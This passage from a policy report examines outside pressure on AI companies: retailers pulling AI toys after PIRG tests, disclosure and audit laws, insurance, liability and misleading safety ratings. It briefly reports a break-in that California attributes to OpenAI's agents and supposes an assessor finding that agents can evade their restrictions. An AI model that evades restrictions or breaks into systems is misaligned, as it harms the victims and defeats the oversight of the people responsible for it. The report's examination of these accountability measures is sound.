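Retailers reacted faster the second time. Within days, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the toys that PIRG flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). On November 23, more than 155 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. By December 2, Amazon had removed most of them, including dozens that PIRG and NBC News had identified in tests, but eBay had not (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). Brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys there, though a campaigner quoted in *Amazon pulls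 AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) finds it unclear how approval will work.

PIRG cannot take all the credit for Amazon unlisting most AI chatbot toys. California had passed a four-year ban in September on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16, starting January 1, 2027, and New York's governor signed a five-year ban on November 24. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon would have had to stop selling many of these toys in California within weeks, and that the company said it would comply.

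There are no sales figures to show whether parents stopped buying the toys after the first report, and campaigners complained that more kept appearing online. The clearest pressure came from OpenAI and Amazon, which could each cut off a toymaker with a single decision. That helps less against the largest AI companies, because no supplier can suspend OpenAI's access to a chatbot the way OpenAI could suspend FoloToy's.

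### Whether hospitals act on ECRI's warnings

No published study appears to have examined whether hospitals change their practice after ECRI puts a hazard on its annual list, or whether fewer patients get hurt. The slow adoption of safer feeding-tube connectors suggests that a well-known danger can persist for years even when a remedy exists. Hospitals might have adopted the connectors even more slowly without the warnings, so the delay doesn't prove that the warnings are useless.

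ECRI could test fairly cheaply whether extra help leads hospitals to act on its warnings. Before publishing its next list, it could ask 200 hospitals whether they have a written rule on chatbots, then offer a random half of them help in acting on the chatbot warning. If 60% of the helped hospitals had a rule six months later and only 40% of the others did, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. Because every hospital could still read the list, the comparison would measure only the effect of the extra help. It would not show that patients were safer, but it would be better evidence than exists now.

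### Duties to disclose and duties to be assessed

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to publish information about their safety work, rather than to let an outsider check that work.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk. A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently say so and still comply. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an outside test that contradicts a company's statement could help the state bring a case. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and creates a state office to oversee developers.

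California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual independent audits of the largest models starting in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The EU's code of practice goes further than the two state laws. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for a qualified evaluator in good time and cannot find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The AI Act, which underlies the code, lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. This is the strongest legal backing for independent evaluation, but it only lets the Commission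 inspect when it sees a need and does not guarantee regular assessments.

| Rule or proposal | Duty to disclose | Duty to be assessed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework and reports on new models | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | None |
| EU code of practice | Safety documents, mostly to the EU's AI Office | Yes for the riskiest models, with exceptions, if the company signs |
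| EU AI Act | Technical documents and incident reports to the authorities | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model |
| Licensed private verifiers | Depends on the scheme | Usually only if the company opts in |

Under the proposals in the last row, a government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify companies that meet them. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm that their AI causes. Private bodies could update standards faster than a legislature could. But if a certificate protects companies in court, they will look for the most lenient body unless someone else assigns them one, as was done with auditors in the Gujarat trial.

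When assessment is voluntary, it is also hard to tell why a company declines. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to post their hygiene grades online, and only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. An AI company that declines an assessment might likewise be hiding something or just be confident, and making assessment mandatory would remove that doubt.

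### Large customers, insurers and courts

A government or hospital group can make an assessment a condition of purchase without waiting for a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defense. A single hospital has little leverage over OpenAI, but several hundred buying together have more. Their contract could require notice of major changes and let an assessor of their choice test the version they use. To reach models that OpenAI uses only internally, the contract would have to cover the whole company, and OpenAI might give up the sale rather than agree to that.

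**Insurance.** Car insurers pay for crash tests because safer cars mean fewer claims. Suppose an insurer covers an AI company for up to $100 million and estimates a 4% chance each year of paying the full amount. Its expected cost is $4 million a year. If an audit convinces the insurer that the chance is 2%, it could offer a discount of up to $2 million. That would cover the low end of the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit.

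This works for ordinary harms, but an insurer whose liability is capped at $100 million pays the same for a disaster that does $100 billion of damage as for one that does $100 million. It has no financial reason to care about the difference, and the company would be bankrupt either way. Insurers may also exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to government to have explicit cover for those risks.

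**Liability** may be the strongest of these pressures, but it is largely untested. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Outside findings could be important evidence in such a case. If an assessor warns a company in May that its agents can evade their restrictions, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in in July.

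The same logic gives companies a reason not to invite an assessor. OpenAI let METR investigate the break-in, and METR's published report could now help the state's lawyers. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a refusal to be assessed as a sign of carelessness, so that staying ignorant would not be safe. It is too early to tell whether the suit, which is less than three weeks old, will make companies more careful or just more secretive.

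### When a good rating reassures too much

Companies like to quote outside testers who have criticized them less than before. FoloToy describes PIRG's finding that Kumma was "better behaved" as "meaningful external validation". The toymaker Miko told Newsweek that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. PIRG was comparing Miko with a handful of other toys, two of which gave sexually explicit answers. PIRG's researchers still warned parents about the recordings such toys make, and its campaign director, R.J. Cross, does not think AI belongs in children's toys.

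People may also assume that a good grade covers things the grader didn't test. Kang, in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception*, found that New York restaurants with an A for hygiene also got higher ratings for food, decor and service. Clean restaurants may be better in other ways too, but the ratings were more strongly associated with the letter grade than with the inspection score behind it, so some diners were probably reacting to the grade itself.

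False reassurance from a safety test can do more harm than the test prevents. Suppose 10 of 100 AI toys are dangerous, and a test catches six of them and passes every safe toy. If shops remove those six, four dangerous toys remain among the 94 that passed, or about 4%. But if parents trust the passing toys so much that they let children use them three times as long, children will spend 20% more time with dangerous toys than before. In this example, the test does more good than harm only if children use each toy for less than two and a half times as long as before.

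A chatbot that passes a test of medical questions could have the same effect if patients stop checking its answers with a doctor. The danger is probably greatest for frontier AI, where a company could quote an assessor's judgment that catastrophic risk is low long after it has trained a more capable model.

Testers can limit how companies use their findings. Consumer Reports, for example, forbids companies from using its ratings in advertising. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A toy's label might read "passed 200 test conversations in November 2026; privacy not tested". Parents could see what the tester had checked, though the label would be of little use in advertising.
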